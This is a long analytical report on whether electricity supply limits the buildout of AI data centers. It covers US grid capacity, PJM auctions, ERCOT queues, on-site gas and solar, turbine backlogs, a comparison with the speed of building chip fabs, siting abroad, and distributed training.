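The United States generates enough electricity over a year for the AI data centers that companies plan to open in the next few years. But some regions lack spare capacity when demand peaks, or lack lines to carry the power to new sites. If Patel's forecasts hold and 70% of new capacity keeps going to the United States, American sites will need power for about 35 GW of new servers in 2027 and 49 GW in 2028, up from 21 GW in 2026. Cooling and losses would bring the three-year total to about 130 GW.

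### Energy over a year

American data centers of all kinds used 183 TWh of electricity in 2024, according to Knowledge Problem. The United States as a whole used 4,195 TWh in 2025, and the World Economic Forum reports that the US Energy Information Administration expected this to rise to 4,268 TWh in 2026 and 4,391 TWh in 2027.

Those forecasts are hard to reconcile with Patel's. In Epoch AI's cost model, a gigawatt of servers uses 7.1 TWh a year, so the 21 GW Patel expected in 2026 would use about 150 TWh in a full year. If sites open evenly through each year, AI alone would add about 75 TWh in 2026 and 200 TWh in 2027. The agency forecasts growth of only 73 TWh and 123 TWh for all uses. Perhaps many chips will be switched on later than Patel expects, or the agency's forecast is too low. It may also leave out some on-site generation.

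Even on Patel's figures, new power plants could supply much of the energy. Developers planned to add a record 86 GW of large power projects in 2026, more than half of it solar, according to Wolf Street's *WHOOSH Goes Demand for Electricity. US Power Generation by Source in 2025* (2026). If solar farms average a quarter of their maximum output, 43 GW of solar would generate about 94 TWh a year, enough for 13 GW of AI servers. Existing gas plants could also run more hours. But solar farms generate nothing at night, and most gas plants are already running when demand is highest.

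### The hour of highest demand

Supply has to match demand at every moment, so grid planners need enough power plants for the hottest afternoon or coldest morning of the year. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid, projected in 2025 that summer peak demand would grow by more than 224 GW in ten years. That was 69% more growth than it had projected a year earlier, according to Osmonbekov (2026), in *AI wants electricity now. The electric grid needs years to catch up*. Rob Gramlich, who runs the consulting firm Grid Strategies, told her that data centers account for about half of the growth in demand. Electric cars, electric heating and new factories account for the rest.

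NERC's short-term outlook is more favorable. It found no high-risk regions for the summer of 2026, although analysts called this a reprieve (Larson, 2026, *Why a Calmer Summer Outlook Hasn’t Settled the Capacity Question*). In November it said that the supply outlook for winter had also improved, even though it expected demand to rise in 21 of 23 regions (Skinner, *New Data Centers Will Add Pressure to US Power Grid This Winter*).

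The most visible shortage is in PJM's region, which covers 67 million people in 13 states and Washington, D.C., and includes the world's largest cluster of data centers, in Northern Virginia. PJM holds auctions in which plant owners commit to being available in a future year. In July 2026, it bought capacity for the year starting in June 2028 and fell 6,831 MW short of its requirement (PJM, 2026), which is meant to limit supply shortages to one event in ten years. PJM still had a reserve margin of 14.7%, and said the shortfall meant slimmer reserves and more risk, but not necessarily blackouts.

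The auction secured only 525 MW from new plants and upgrades, while forecast peak demand rose by about 2,000 MW from the previous auction.

The auction price reached its cap of $325 per megawatt per day. Without the cap, it would have reached about $555, according to New Project Media's *PJM auction hits price cap, clears 6.8 GW short of reliability requirement*. Over a year, those prices come to $119 million and $202 million per gigawatt, or 1 to 2% of the $12 billion a gigawatt of servers rents for. AI companies could easily pay the higher price. But utilities buy capacity for households in the same auction, so PJM and the state governors agreed on a cap to protect consumers. PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026) warns that such a cap can reduce investment in new supply.

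### Why requests exceed real projects

By October 2025, data center developers had asked ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, to connect 143.5 GW, Works in Progress reports. The highest demand ERCOT had ever served was 85.9 GW. The consulting firm Ascend Analytics estimates that more than 80% of new large loads seeking a connection there will lack matching generation by 2030, according to *Texas hits new peak demand record, but supply constraints will limit growth* (Wilden, 2026).

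Developers can't intend to build all 143.5 GW of the data centers proposed in Texas, which would cost nearly $6 trillion at Van Nieuwerburgh's figure of $41 billion per gigawatt of site power. But if Texas connected only a fifth of them, that would still be 29 GW, more than Patel expected the entire country to add in 2026.

Requests pile up because they cost little and grid operators generally handle them in order of arrival. Developers file the same project in several places and apply before they have customers. As the wait gets longer, they have more reason to apply early, which makes the wait longer still. Works in Progress reports that applicants have withdrawn 72% of connection requests made since 2000. That figure appears to describe mainly power plants, but data center developers have the same incentives.

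The size of the PJM shortfall depends heavily on uncertain forecasts. PJM planned an emergency purchase of about 6,800 MW to fill the gap. By November, utilities had lowered their forecasts for large customers, and analysts at the investment bank Jefferies thought PJM might need as little as 630 MW, according to *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (Howland, 2026). That would make more than 90% of the planned purchase unnecessary without any new power plants. However, some of the demand removed from the forecasts may only be delayed. *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall* (Howland, 2026) reports that PJM expects data center demand in its region to grow by as much as 70 GW by 2038.

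### Is delivery the real problem?

In December 2025, Anson Ho and three colleagues at Epoch AI argued that power is less of a bottleneck than most people think. Ostrovsky made the same case for Epoch in July 2026. Data center owners spend so much on chips that they can afford expensive power. They can get it from gas turbines and solar farms, or by agreeing to use less at peak times. Ostrovsky cites Musk's company xAI, which opened a 140 MW data center in 122 days with gas turbines.

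This argument is based on less demand than Patel expects. Ostrovsky writes that American AI data centers could need 100 GW by the end of the decade. Patel's forecasts imply about 130 GW of new site power by the end of 2028. Anthropic estimated in July 2025 that the American AI sector would need at least 50 GW by 2028, and considered even that a significant challenge. The xAI example shows only that one company could get turbines quickly. It would take 150 projects of that size to match the 21 GW of servers expected in 2026.

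Ostrovsky also points to electricity prices, which have stayed roughly flat since the early 2000s when adjusted for inflation. This shows that supply kept up while demand hardly grew, so it is weak evidence about what would happen if demand grew quickly.

Works in Progress attributes the problem to electricity delivery instead. In Texas, 42% of capacity went unused for half of 2024. When transmission lines are full, grid operators have to use expensive local plants instead of cheap distant ones, and such inefficiencies cost Americans $11.5 billion in 2023. New plants also wait longer to connect to the grid, with the median wait rising from less than 20 months in 2005 to 55 months in 2023. Before a plant connects, the grid operator simulates how it would affect power flows at peak demand and estimates the cost of any upgrades. The developer then decides whether to continue. If one developer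 withdraws, the operator may have to repeat the studies for others.

OpenAI's site in Abilene shows how transmission lines can limit a data center. Oracle's Larry Ellison said the site could grow to as many as 20 buildings, but the Texas grid can supply only eight until new lines are ready, The Information reported. Allianz's *Thinking fast, building slow* also identifies the grid as a bigger constraint than generation, and puts the wait for a connection in congested parts of Northern Virginia at up to seven years.

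PJM disagrees about the cause of its shortage, pointing to problems outside its control. Its *2027/2028 Base Residual Auction Reserve Target Shortfall Report* (2026) says that 57 GW of projects have finished PJM's studies and have signed or received connection agreements, but that local permits, supply shortages and other problems have slowed or stopped many of them. Since 2020, developers have canceled another 24 GW of projects after signing, including 13.5 GW of gas plants. PJM also lost about 54 GW of older plants between 2011 and 2023, just before demand rose sharply.

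PJM has an interest in this explanation because critics blame its queue. But 57 GW is more than eight times the July shortfall, so a faster queue alone would not have filled the gap. PJM's report also has some evidence for the critics' view. Plants that could open by June 2027 probably had to apply between 2015 and 2021, so the slow queue of those years may have kept out plants that PJM needs now. PJM says new applications will take one to two years.

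Works in Progress is therefore right about energy over a year and about delivery at many sites, but it understates the shortage of capacity at peak demand. The same article reports that ERCOT expects to have too little power to meet demand in the summer of 2028.

### Power plants at the data center

Developers who can't wait for grid power can generate their own on site. When xAI's first data center in Memphis opened in 2024, it could reportedly draw only 8 MW from the grid, so the company installed 422 MW of turbines. About 62% of data centers are considering off-grid power, according to Works in Progress.

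Turbine supply limits how far others can follow. GE Vernova has promised 24 GW of turbines a year, enough for about 15 GW of servers after allowing for cooling, losses and spare capacity. AI data centers would have to share those turbines with utilities around the world. If they got half, they could run about 7 GW of servers, or 15% of the American additions that Patel's forecast implies for 2028. Siemens and Mitsubishi would add to this, but turbines for large power plants are unlikely to supply most of the buildout by then.

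The gas itself looks easier to get. The National Center for Energy Analytics' *The Rise of AI* estimates that AI will require American gas production to rise by 10 to 20%. It says the country is technically capable of producing this gas and building the pipelines and power plants, and that the main obstacles are institutional and regulatory.

Piston engines and fuel cells avoid the turbine shortage. The engines resemble those in ships, and each produces a few megawatts or tens of megawatts, so a large site needs many. They start quickly but need more maintenance than turbines. Fuel cells turn gas into electricity through a chemical reaction instead of burning it. They emit very little nitrogen dioxide, which makes them easier to place near homes, but they usually cost more.

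All on-site plants must cope with sudden changes in demand. AI servers' power draw can repeatedly swing by more than half of its maximum within a second, according to IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. A large grid spreads such a swing over many plants, but a few engines or turbines may not respond fast enough, so operators add batteries. IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that many on-site gas projects are still at an early stage, partly because of such technical problems.

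Solar power with batteries needs no fuel or turbines, but far more equipment per gigawatt. Supplying one gigawatt around the clock takes at least 4 GW of panels and, for a 16-hour night, 16 gigawatt-hours of storage. Works in Progress prices four-hour batteries at $1,300 per kilowatt, so the storage would cost about $5.2 billion. An efficient gas plant costs about $2.5 billion per gigawatt.

The batteries would add roughly 13% to the cost of a data center, which an owner in a hurry could afford. But they would run out during a stretch of several cloudy days, so most solar sites would still need gas or a grid connection. Solar also does little to meet PJM's winter peaks in demand, which come around dawn.

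### Using less at the peak

A data center that cuts its electricity use for a few hours a year can connect to the grid without adding to the peak. In 2025, Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University estimated how much of this flexible demand American grids could take. They used hourly demand from 2016 to 2024 for 22 grid areas that cover about 95% of the country's peak demand. They added a constant new load to each area and counted the hours in which the total exceeded the highest seasonal peak the area had already served. In those hours, the new load had to cut its use by the excess.

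| Share of the new load's yearly energy cut | New load the grids could take | Average hours a year with some cut |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 GW | 85 |
| 0.5% | 98 GW | 177 |
| 1% | 126 GW | 366 |

Both Ostrovsky and Works in Progress cite the 76 GW figure, but Works in Progress says that the data centers would have to disconnect for just 22 hours a year. Twenty-two hours is 0.25% of a year, and it would be correct only if the data centers shut off completely each time. In the study, most cuts are partial and spread over about 85 hours. Smaller cuts are easier to manage, but operators need to be ready for them during nearly four times as many hours.

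Batteries could cover many of these cuts. The average interruption in the 76 GW case lasts less than two hours. Four-hour batteries for a full gigawatt would cost $1.3 billion, about 3% of the data center's cost, and an owner who gained even two months of operation would recover the expense. Existing backup generators could also help, although permits usually limit how many hours diesel generators can run.

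CFR says the study found that about 100 GW of new demand could connect soon without new power supply or delivery upgrades. This overstates the result, because the study did not model transmission lines. A region can have enough power plants for a new data center but no line with room to serve it. The study also assumes that the plants that met past peaks are still available and can run for many more hours. Norris and colleagues did not conclude that the country could stop building plants and lines.

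Patel says the American grid has about a terawatt of capacity, most of it idle outside the peak. He says that covering the peak with batteries and extra power plants would free about 20% of that capacity for data centers. That would be 200 GW, more than all the American additions he forecasts through 2028.

Average electricity use leaves room for another 200 GW. The United States was on course to generate about 4,390 TWh in 2026, according to EconoTimes' *EIA Sees U.S. Electric-Power-Sector Generation* (2026). That averages about 500 GW, and the addition would raise it to 700 GW, still well below a terawatt.

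But running an extra 200 GW all year would take about 1,750 TWh, equal to 40% of the electricity the country now generates. Gas plants would have to burn far more fuel, since wind and solar farms can't produce more on demand. In the Duke study, adding 126 GW requires cuts in power use during 366 hours a year. Adding 200 GW would require more frequent and longer cuts, and four-hour batteries might run out before a cut ends. Patel's figure also assumes that power lines can carry the electricity wherever developers build. It is better read as an upper limit than as capacity that companies could use within a few years.

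Grid rules have been slow to allow such arrangements. In June 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) told grid operators to fix their rules for data centers (Sorg and Paullin, 2026, *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules*). The grid operator PJM then proposed to cut power at times to large customers that lacked matching new generation. FERC rejected most of the plan in October because it intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). In November PJM proposed studying new plants and large customers together in a single one-year review, while other operators proposed rules for flexible customers and for those that bring their own capacity (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*).

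Cuts in power use also have to be planned, because when a large customer disconnects without warning, the grid briefly has too much power, which can be as disruptive as too little. 404 Media's *Data Centers Are Easy to Build* reports that lights flickered in homes from Washington to Chicago when one data center suddenly disconnected from PJM's grid. NERC has since ordered action on such disconnections, according to Utility Dive's *Trendline on Reliability*.

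### Permits, pollution, labor and bills

On-site gas plants expose people living nearby to pollution. The Memphis turbines reportedly lacked pollution controls, and researchers at the University of Tennessee found that nitrogen dioxide, which can aggravate lung disease, rose sharply in nearby neighborhoods after xAI installed them. Stricter permits would reduce the harm but could slow installation, and these turbines are attractive because they can be installed quickly.

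Local opposition also slows cleaner plants. PJM cites research from Columbia University's law school showing that developers cancel at least 30% of large wind and solar projects while trying to get a site approved, largely because of local restrictions and opposition.

The supply of workers is another shared limit. At the Abilene site's ratio of workers to capacity, adding 49 GW in a year would take about 200,000 people working at once, many of them electricians. Power plants and substations need the same trades, so a company that avoids the grid queue by building its own plant still has to compete for electricians.

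The dispute over who pays has already delayed new supply. PJM's independent market monitor attributed $6.3 billion, or 38%, of the costs in the July auction to data centers (Howland, 2026, *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs*). Over four auctions, data centers accounted for nearly half of the $63.6 billion in costs. In September, PJM postponed its emergency purchase after FERC approved only part of the plan, mainly because of concerns about how to divide the costs (Howland, 2026, *FERC chair slams PJM 'mess'*).

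Data centers do not always raise other customers' bills. Ostrovsky cites a 2025 Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory study that associated growing demand with lower average electricity prices at the state level, because more sales spread out the grid's fixed costs. That works while the grid has spare capacity. In early 2026, wholesale prices in PJM's region were 76% higher than a year before, and PJM's market monitor attributed up to a quarter of the increase to data centers. *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States*, a Columbia University review, concludes that future prices will depend on how well regulators and utilities apply rules that stop costs from shifting to households.

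### The risk of building too much

The physicist Amory Lovins warned in 2025 that AI's electricity needs are highly uncertain and that forecasters exaggerate them. He argued that the AI boom was becoming an excuse to build unneeded gas, coal and nuclear plants, which would raise everyone's costs. Where data centers do need power, he favors solar and other renewables because developers can build them quickly and cheaply.

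The revised forecasts in PJM and the turbine bust of the early 2000s support his warning about demand. But AI companies have reason to risk building too many power plants. A gigawatt of efficient gas plants costs about $2.5 billion, and a gigawatt of idle servers loses that much rent in two to three months. If AI demand is lower than expected, electric cars, heating and factories could use some of the new supply, although not always in the same places.

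Household customers gain little if a new plant lets a data center open sooner, but they may pay for the plant for decades if the data center never opens. Kathryn Burke of the insurance firm Marsh told Osmonbekov that utilities are therefore asking developers for more money up front. She expects 50 to 60% of data center projects to take longer than the one to two years that companies hope for.

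## Which can be expanded faster, fabs or power supply?

Companies can usually add power faster than chip production if they generate some of the power themselves. A new leading-edge fab takes three to five years to reach full output, and it can't run without EUV tools from ASML. Transmission lines and nuclear reactors take far longer than fabs, but developers can buy engines, small turbines, fuel cells or batteries instead. By 2028, AI companies may want more of this equipment than its makers can deliver, which would remove power's speed advantage.

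### How long each part takes

In the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), held in April, Wei said that a fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to ramp up to planned output. An entirely new process takes longer. In July, TSMC said it takes five to seven years to develop A14, its successor to N2, and to build and ramp up the capacity.

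Waits for power vary so much that individual projects are more informative than averages. The table includes the 550-mile SunZia power line from New Mexico to Arizona, the two newest reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, and the planned restart of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

| Addition | Permits | Manufacture | Construction | Total | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fab | Vary by site | Overlaps with construction | 2 to 3 years | 2 to 3 years | Wei, April 2026 |
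| EUV tool | None | Many months, plus the wait for a slot | Months to rebuild and test | Probably over 2 years | ASML's statements, October 2026 |
| Production ramp | None | None | 1 to 2 years | 1 to 2 years | Wei, April 2026 |
| Data center building | Vary by site | Overlaps with construction | 8 months at the fastest | 1 to 3.6 years for a full gigawatt | Patel, 2026; Epoch AI, 2025 |
| Large gas turbine | Overlap with the wait | 2 to 4 years, mostly waiting | Ends after delivery | At least 2 to 4 years | Pandey and colleagues, 2025 |
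| Small turbine or engine | Air permit | Short if rented | Weeks to months | 4 months at the fastest | xAI in Memphis, from Ostrovsky, 2026 |
| Solar with batteries | Vary by site | Months | About a year | 1 to 2 years | Rough estimate for an off-grid site |
| Large transformer | None | Up to 3 years | Months | About 3 years | Hoffman, from techsoda, 2026 |
| High-voltage line | 17 years | Overlaps with construction | About 3 years, as planned | About 20 years | SunZia, 2006 to 2026 |
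| New reactor | 4 years | Overlaps with construction | 10 to 11 years | 15 to 16 years | Vogtle, 2008 to 2024 |
| Restarted reactor | Overlap with repairs | Overlaps with repairs | About 3 years, as planned | About 3 years | Three Mile Island, 2024 to 2027 |

The figure for EUV tools is an inference. ASML expects its planned output to fall short of demand in both 2027 and 2028, so a buyer who had not reserved a tool by late 2026 would probably wait until at least 2029. Buyers with reservations will get theirs sooner.

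### Two fabs in Arizona

TSMC announced its first Arizona fab in May 2020 and started construction in 2021. TSMC says the fab entered volume production in the fourth quarter of 2024, about four and a half years after the announcement.

The second fab will take slightly longer. TSMC announced it in December 2022, and the building was complete by January 2026. Zhang reports that in October workers were still moving in and installing tools, and that TSMC expected volume production in the third quarter of 2027, at least a year and a half after the building was complete. At its fastest pace, Amazon could build two data centers in that time, one after the other.

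TSMC could have finished the second fab sooner. It had planned to start production there in 2028 but moved the date up at American customers' request, Focus Taiwan reported. But most of the remaining time was for installing and adjusting the tools, and even strong customer demand moved production up by only a few months.

TSMC can move faster in Taiwan. In October 2026 it announced an extra 3-nanometer fab in Tainan, which is due to start volume production in the first half of 2028, 15 to 20 months later. TSMC did not say when construction began, so work may already have been under way. The site also has other 3-nanometer fabs, with trained staff and suppliers nearby. A company without those advantages should expect a schedule closer to Arizona's.

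Fab capacity can also grow a lot in a single year if the company foresaw the demand and started building early enough. TSMC expects annual capacity for its 2-nanometer processes to more than double in 2027, Zhang reports, because it began building those fabs years ago. Long lead times mainly limit how quickly a company can respond to unexpected demand.

### Gas turbines in Memphis

xAI could open its turbine-powered Memphis data center in 122 days in 2024 partly because it did not have to put up a building. It moved into an idle appliance factory with a gas line nearby.

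xAI also did not wait for an air permit. It argued that temporary turbines did not need one. The county health department granted a permit for 15 turbines in July 2025, about a year after the site opened. If xAI had waited for that permit before running any turbines, the project would have taken well over a year. Memphis therefore shows how fast a company can install turbines, but other developers can't count on starting them before they have permission.

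Patel thinks Musk chose Memphis partly for its grid, water and gas connections, but would choose Texas now because of the regulatory trouble in Memphis. xAI put a later power plant across the state border in Mississippi. Moving to a place with friendlier regulation can shorten the wait, and it is easier for a data center than for a leading-edge fab, which relies on specialized suppliers and staff.

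### A power line and three reactors

Developers proposed the SunZia transmission line in 2006 to carry wind power from New Mexico toward Arizona and California. The line can carry about 3 GW. The federal government approved the final route in May 2023, and construction started that September, with completion planned for 2026. Construction took roughly three years, after the developers had spent 17 years on permits, route changes and agreements with landowners.

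Construction took longer than licensing at Vogtle. Georgia Power and its partners applied for a federal license in 2008 and received it in 2012. They expected the two reactors to open in 2016 and 2017, but the first began commercial operation in July 2023 and the second in April 2024. Together they produce about 2.2 GW, enough for less than 2 GW of servers. Patel expects AI companies to add 70 GW of capacity in 2028, so reactors started today can contribute almost nothing to this decade's buildout.

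Restarting a closed reactor is much faster. In September 2024, the power company Constellation announced that it would reopen Three Mile Island Unit 1, which had closed in 2019, and sell the electricity to Microsoft. Constellation first planned to restart the unit in 2028, then in 2025 moved the target to 2027. But the unit would produce only 835 MW, and few other closed American reactors are in good enough condition to restart.

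### The turbine backlog

Large gas turbines look like the power industry's closest equivalent to leading-edge fabs. Only GE Vernova, Siemens and Mitsubishi make the turbines for the most efficient gas plants, which use the gas turbine's waste heat to run a steam turbine. GE Vernova took in $29.3 billion of new orders in the third quarter of 2026, 96% more than a year earlier, excluding acquisitions and currency changes. It was selling far more than it could deliver, so its backlog grew by $20 billion in three months, according to *GE Vernova* (2026), a German summary of its results.

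These totals cover the whole company, which also makes grid equipment and wind turbines. Industrial Info Resources' *GE Vernova Touts Strong, if Slower, Gas Turbine Orders* suggests that gas turbines were not the main reason for the jump. Industrial Info Resources is tracking more than $55 billion in projects involving GE Vernova, with a little over $15 billion of that in the United States and Canada. American data centers therefore compete for turbines with power companies worldwide.

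Patel's interviewer in March put the combined potential output of the three companies at 60 GW a year. If AI companies got half of that, they could run 18 or 19 GW of servers after allowing for cooling, losses and spare capacity. That is about a quarter of the additions Patel forecasts for 2028.

Parts can delay turbines further. Musk told the same interviewer that the wait for a particular blade in one turbine he wanted extended beyond 2030. Some buyers anticipated the shortage and reserved turbines between 2023 and 2025, and Patel says these buyers now charge a premium to deploy them. A late developer can pay this premium to get a turbine sooner, but someone else has to wait longer because the payment doesn't produce another turbine.

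### Why the slowest option does not decide

A developer who needs electricity can choose among several sources, so the time to get it depends on the fastest source that can supply enough. A chipmaker that needs more capacity has to complete every step. It can order tools while it builds the fab, but it needs both before it can start the ramp. In simplified form:

time to add power = min(engines, turbines, solar with batteries, grid connection)

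time to add chips = max(fab, EUV tools) + production ramp

With Wei's figures, the second formula gives three to five years for a fab if the EUV tools arrive before the building is finished. The first formula could give about a year for power, even if a grid connection takes seven years, if engines can supply the electricity instead.

Patel counts more than 16 manufacturers of gas-fired generating equipment. About ten of them make piston engines of a suitable size. Some of those companies also supply the car industry and could shift capacity as that business shrinks. The cloud company Nebius is using ship engines to power a data center for Microsoft in New Jersey. Bloom Energy, which makes fuel cells, can recover the cost of a factory expansion quickly, so expanding is less risky for it than for a chipmaker.

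Much of this equipment is expensive. The interviewer put a large, efficient gas plant at $1,500 per kilowatt, and Patel said the alternatives could cost as much as $3,500. The difference is $2 billion per gigawatt of generating capacity, or about $3.3 billion per gigawatt of servers. At a rent of $12 billion a year, the faster option pays for itself if it gets the servers running a little over three months sooner, so a developer facing a three-year wait for turbines would easily accept the extra cost. Some estimates for efficient gas plants are closer to $2,500 per kilowatt, which would make the difference smaller.

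EUV tools have no comparable substitute, and ASML can't quickly add a second source for the tools' parts. The tool has four main components. ASML's subsidiary Cymer makes the light source in San Diego, a site in Connecticut makes the stage that moves the mask, and European factories make the wafer stage and the optics. ASML can only build more tools if production of all four increases.

This argument is weaker for 2026 and 2027 than for the end of the decade, because chipmakers ran short of cleanrooms before they ran short of EUV tools. But tools may already be getting harder to buy. Zhang reports that in July TSMC's Wendell Huang foresaw no bottlenecks, but by October he was calling equipment supply tight, though Huang said TSMC had prepared with its suppliers well in advance.

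### Do permits and power lines reverse the answer?

If data centers could use only grid power, power would often take longer to expand than chip production, because the wait for a grid connection can exceed five years. The SunZia transmission line took about four times as long as either Arizona fab. Fabs also need permits, and TSMC was still applying for permits for its fourth Arizona fab in January 2026, but permitting has not delayed TSMC by anything close to 17 years.

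On-site power avoids the wait for new power lines but not for air permits. Patel acknowledges that the permits are a challenge, but says the Trump administration has made them much easier to get and that developers can choose remote parts of Texas, Wyoming or New Mexico. Workers can live in temporary housing for the three to twelve months they are needed, since their wages are small compared with the cost of the GPUs.

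Patel expects about half of the capacity that companies add near the end of the decade to use on-site power, which would require far more generating equipment. Half of the 70 GW he forecasts for 2028 would be 35 GW of servers, which need 56 to 60 GW of generating capacity. The three large turbine makers could barely supply that much even if they sold to nobody else, and Patel considers their most efficient plants a poor fit for on-site use. Makers of engines, fuel cells and smaller turbines would therefore have to supply most of it.

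Patel says his firm tracks hundreds of gigawatts of orders for such equipment, which suggests its makers have a reason to expand. But buyers can cancel or delay orders, and he did not say how many gigawatts the factories can deliver a year. His claim that power will scale is convincing for 2026 and 2027, when the quantities are smaller. For 2028, it depends on factories, many of which have not yet expanded.

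The power options are also less independent than the number of manufacturers suggests. Most engines, turbines, solar farms and grid connections need transformers and switchgear, and all of them need electricians. A three-year wait for a large transformer could delay a site whichever generator its owner chooses. The United States has about 800,000 electricians, according to Patel's interviewer, and not all of them can do this work. Patel expects their wages to double or triple, which would attract more people, but they would need time to train.

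Data center builders are trying to move some of this work into factories. Patel describes two-megawatt blocks that convert high-voltage power for the servers, and whole rows of racks that arrive with cooling, power and network equipment already connected. The new designs may cause their own delays, and much of the manufacturing would be in Asia.

The argument that power supply expands more slowly than fabs is therefore strongest for sites that must run on grid power and for equipment that every site needs. It is weaker for companies that can choose their location, pay for expensive generators and order transformers early, as the largest AI companies can.

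### A shortage, year by year

Suppose AI companies have enough chips and power for 100 GW when demand jumps far above that. Existing fabs keep adding 20 GW of chips a year, and existing power projects add 15 GW. Companies immediately order engines, turbines and new fabs. The engines add another 10 GW of power a year from year 1, the new fabs add another 20 GW of chips a year from year 3, and the turbines add another 20 GW of power a year from year 4.

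| End of year | Chips (GW) | Power (GW) | Running (GW) | Binding limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | Both |
| 1 | 120 | 125 | 120 | Chips |
| 2 | 140 | 150 | 140 | Chips |
| 3 | 180 | 175 | 175 | Power |
| 4 | 220 | 220 | 220 | Both |
| 5 | 260 | 265 | 260 | Chips |

Turbines take the longest to arrive, but power alone is the limit only in year 3, because the engines provide enough power for most of the wait. Without engines, power would be the limit every year from year 1 onward, and by year 5 there would be 45 GW of chips without power to run them. If the engines arrived on time but the fabs opened a year late, chips would be the limit in all five years after the jump.

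The example assumes that developers keep installing engines in years 1 and 2 while power goes unused. In practice they might stop, which would leave them with less power when the new fabs open in year 3.

Power could become the limit on AI computing around 2028, when TSMC's new 3-nanometer fabs will be increasing production but many of the large turbines that developers ordered in late 2025 will not yet have arrived. Whether it does depends largely on how many engines, fuel cells and small turbines companies order while chips are still scarce.

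## Is electricity scarce everywhere or only in some places?

Electricity for AI is scarce in some places, including several that developers favor, but not in the world as a whole. Data centers of all kinds use less than 2% of the world's electricity, and most AI work can run thousands of miles from the people who use it. A shortage in Virginia therefore need not limit AI computing worldwide if companies can build elsewhere in time. They also need chips to put there, and China has plenty of power but not enough chips.

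### World totals and local limits

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, estimates that data centers used 485 TWh of electricity in 2025. In November 2026, it raised its projection for 2030 from 950 TWh to about 1,000 TWh under governments' stated policies, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). The world used 28,600 TWh in 2025, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks*. Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030* reports that the agency forecasts 33,600 TWh for 2030. Data centers' share of world electricity use would rise from 1.7% to 3.0%, and they would account for about a tenth of the growth in demand.

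Patel expects much faster growth than the agency does. At 7.1 TWh a year per gigawatt of servers, the agency's extra 515 TWh would power about 73 GW of servers. Patel forecasts 80 GW of additions in 2026 and 2027, rising to 150 GW by the end of 2028. If he is right, data centers could use about 1,550 TWh in 2029, still less than 5% of the world's electricity.

Developers want to build in the same few places. If they built every planned project, data centers in some of the main growth markets would need more power than those entire markets now use at peak, according to a Jiemian News summary of the agency's November report. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026) lists Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland as places where plans far exceed what the grid can now support. Morales (2026), in *AI data center power demand will double by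 2030*, cites the agency's count of 93 large AI projects that would together draw about 50 GW. Britain has 140 proposed data centers that would need 50 GW, 5 GW more than the country's peak demand (IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030*).

These are plans, and developers will abandon many of them. But two of the four places on the list are Nordic countries, which people often recommend as an alternative to crowded American grids. A developer who leaves Virginia because of its connection queue may therefore face another in Denmark. Connection queues are also common worldwide. IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030* counts more than 2,500 GW of stalled projects, including power plants, batteries and large users, and estimates that grid operators could connect up to 1,600 GW of them sooner.

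### Sending the work instead of the power

It is usually easier to build data centers where electricity is available than to transmit the electricity to them. The 3 GW SunZia power line took about 20 years. Data is much easier to transmit. If a gigawatt of servers produced a billion tokens a second, at about four bytes each, the output would be 32 gigabits a second. A single pair of fibers in a modern undersea cable can carry several hundred times that.

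Distance adds little delay for most users. Light travels through fiber at about 200,000 kilometers a second, so a round trip of 14,000 kilometers, roughly from Virginia to Norway and back, takes 70 milliseconds. A chatbot that writes 100 tokens a second produces seven tokens in that time, and the user waits for the round trip only once, before the answer begins. No user is waiting during training or batch jobs, such as summarizing a million documents overnight. Live voice conversation is more sensitive to delay, and robots and trading systems may need computers nearby.

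Law and security restrict more of this work than delay does. European law restricts the transfer of personal data to countries with weaker protection, and banks, hospitals and governments often want their data processed at home. Developers also worry about theft. A model with a trillion weights takes up about 2 terabytes, which fits on one storage drive, so a company may not want to keep a copy where it distrusts the government or the local staff. American export controls determine which countries can receive the best chips. A remote site also needs skilled technicians, although far fewer to run it than to build it.

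Patel's figures suggest that these obstacles are strong, or that American power is less scarce than people claim, because about 70% of new AI capacity in 2026 was going to the United States despite its queues. Both explanations are probably partly right. A gigawatt rents for $12 billion a year, so a company that couldn't get power at home would have a very good reason to look abroad.

### Training one model at distant sites

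Training is the hardest of these jobs to divide between sites, because the chips working on one model must keep exchanging results. Usually, each site holds a full copy of the model and processes its own share of the data. After each step, the sites combine their corrections to the weights. For a trillion weights at two bytes each, one set of corrections is 16 terabits. Sending one set and then receiving another over a connection of 10 terabits a second would take about three seconds. If a step takes 30 seconds, the exchange adds about a tenth to the training time, or less if the chips keep calculating while the data travel.

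Researchers have also found ways to train models with less frequent communication between chips. In *DiLoCo* (2023), Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind divided the training of a small language model among eight groups of chips. Each group trained alone for hundreds of steps before sharing its changes. The groups communicated 500 times less than in ordinary training, and the model performed just as well. In 2024, the startup Prime Intellect used a version of this method to train a model with 10 billion weights on machines across three continents. The chips were busy 83% of the time, compared with 96% when all the machines were in the United States.

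Those models were far smaller than the leading ones. Google provides better evidence at large scale, since it trained the largest version of its first Gemini model across several data centers in 2023, using its own network. Epoch AI has outlined a 10 GW training run spread over a dozen sites thousands of kilometers apart. It expects developers to build single sites of several gigawatts first, presumably because one large site is simpler to run.

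Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer* reports the strongest claim, that a Chinese network linking 40 cities with about 34,000 miles of fiber reaches 98% of the efficiency of a single data center. Introl is a data center contractor repeating the network's own figure. Without knowing what job the network was running, we can't tell whether 98% would apply to training a large model, which needs much more communication than running many separate jobs.

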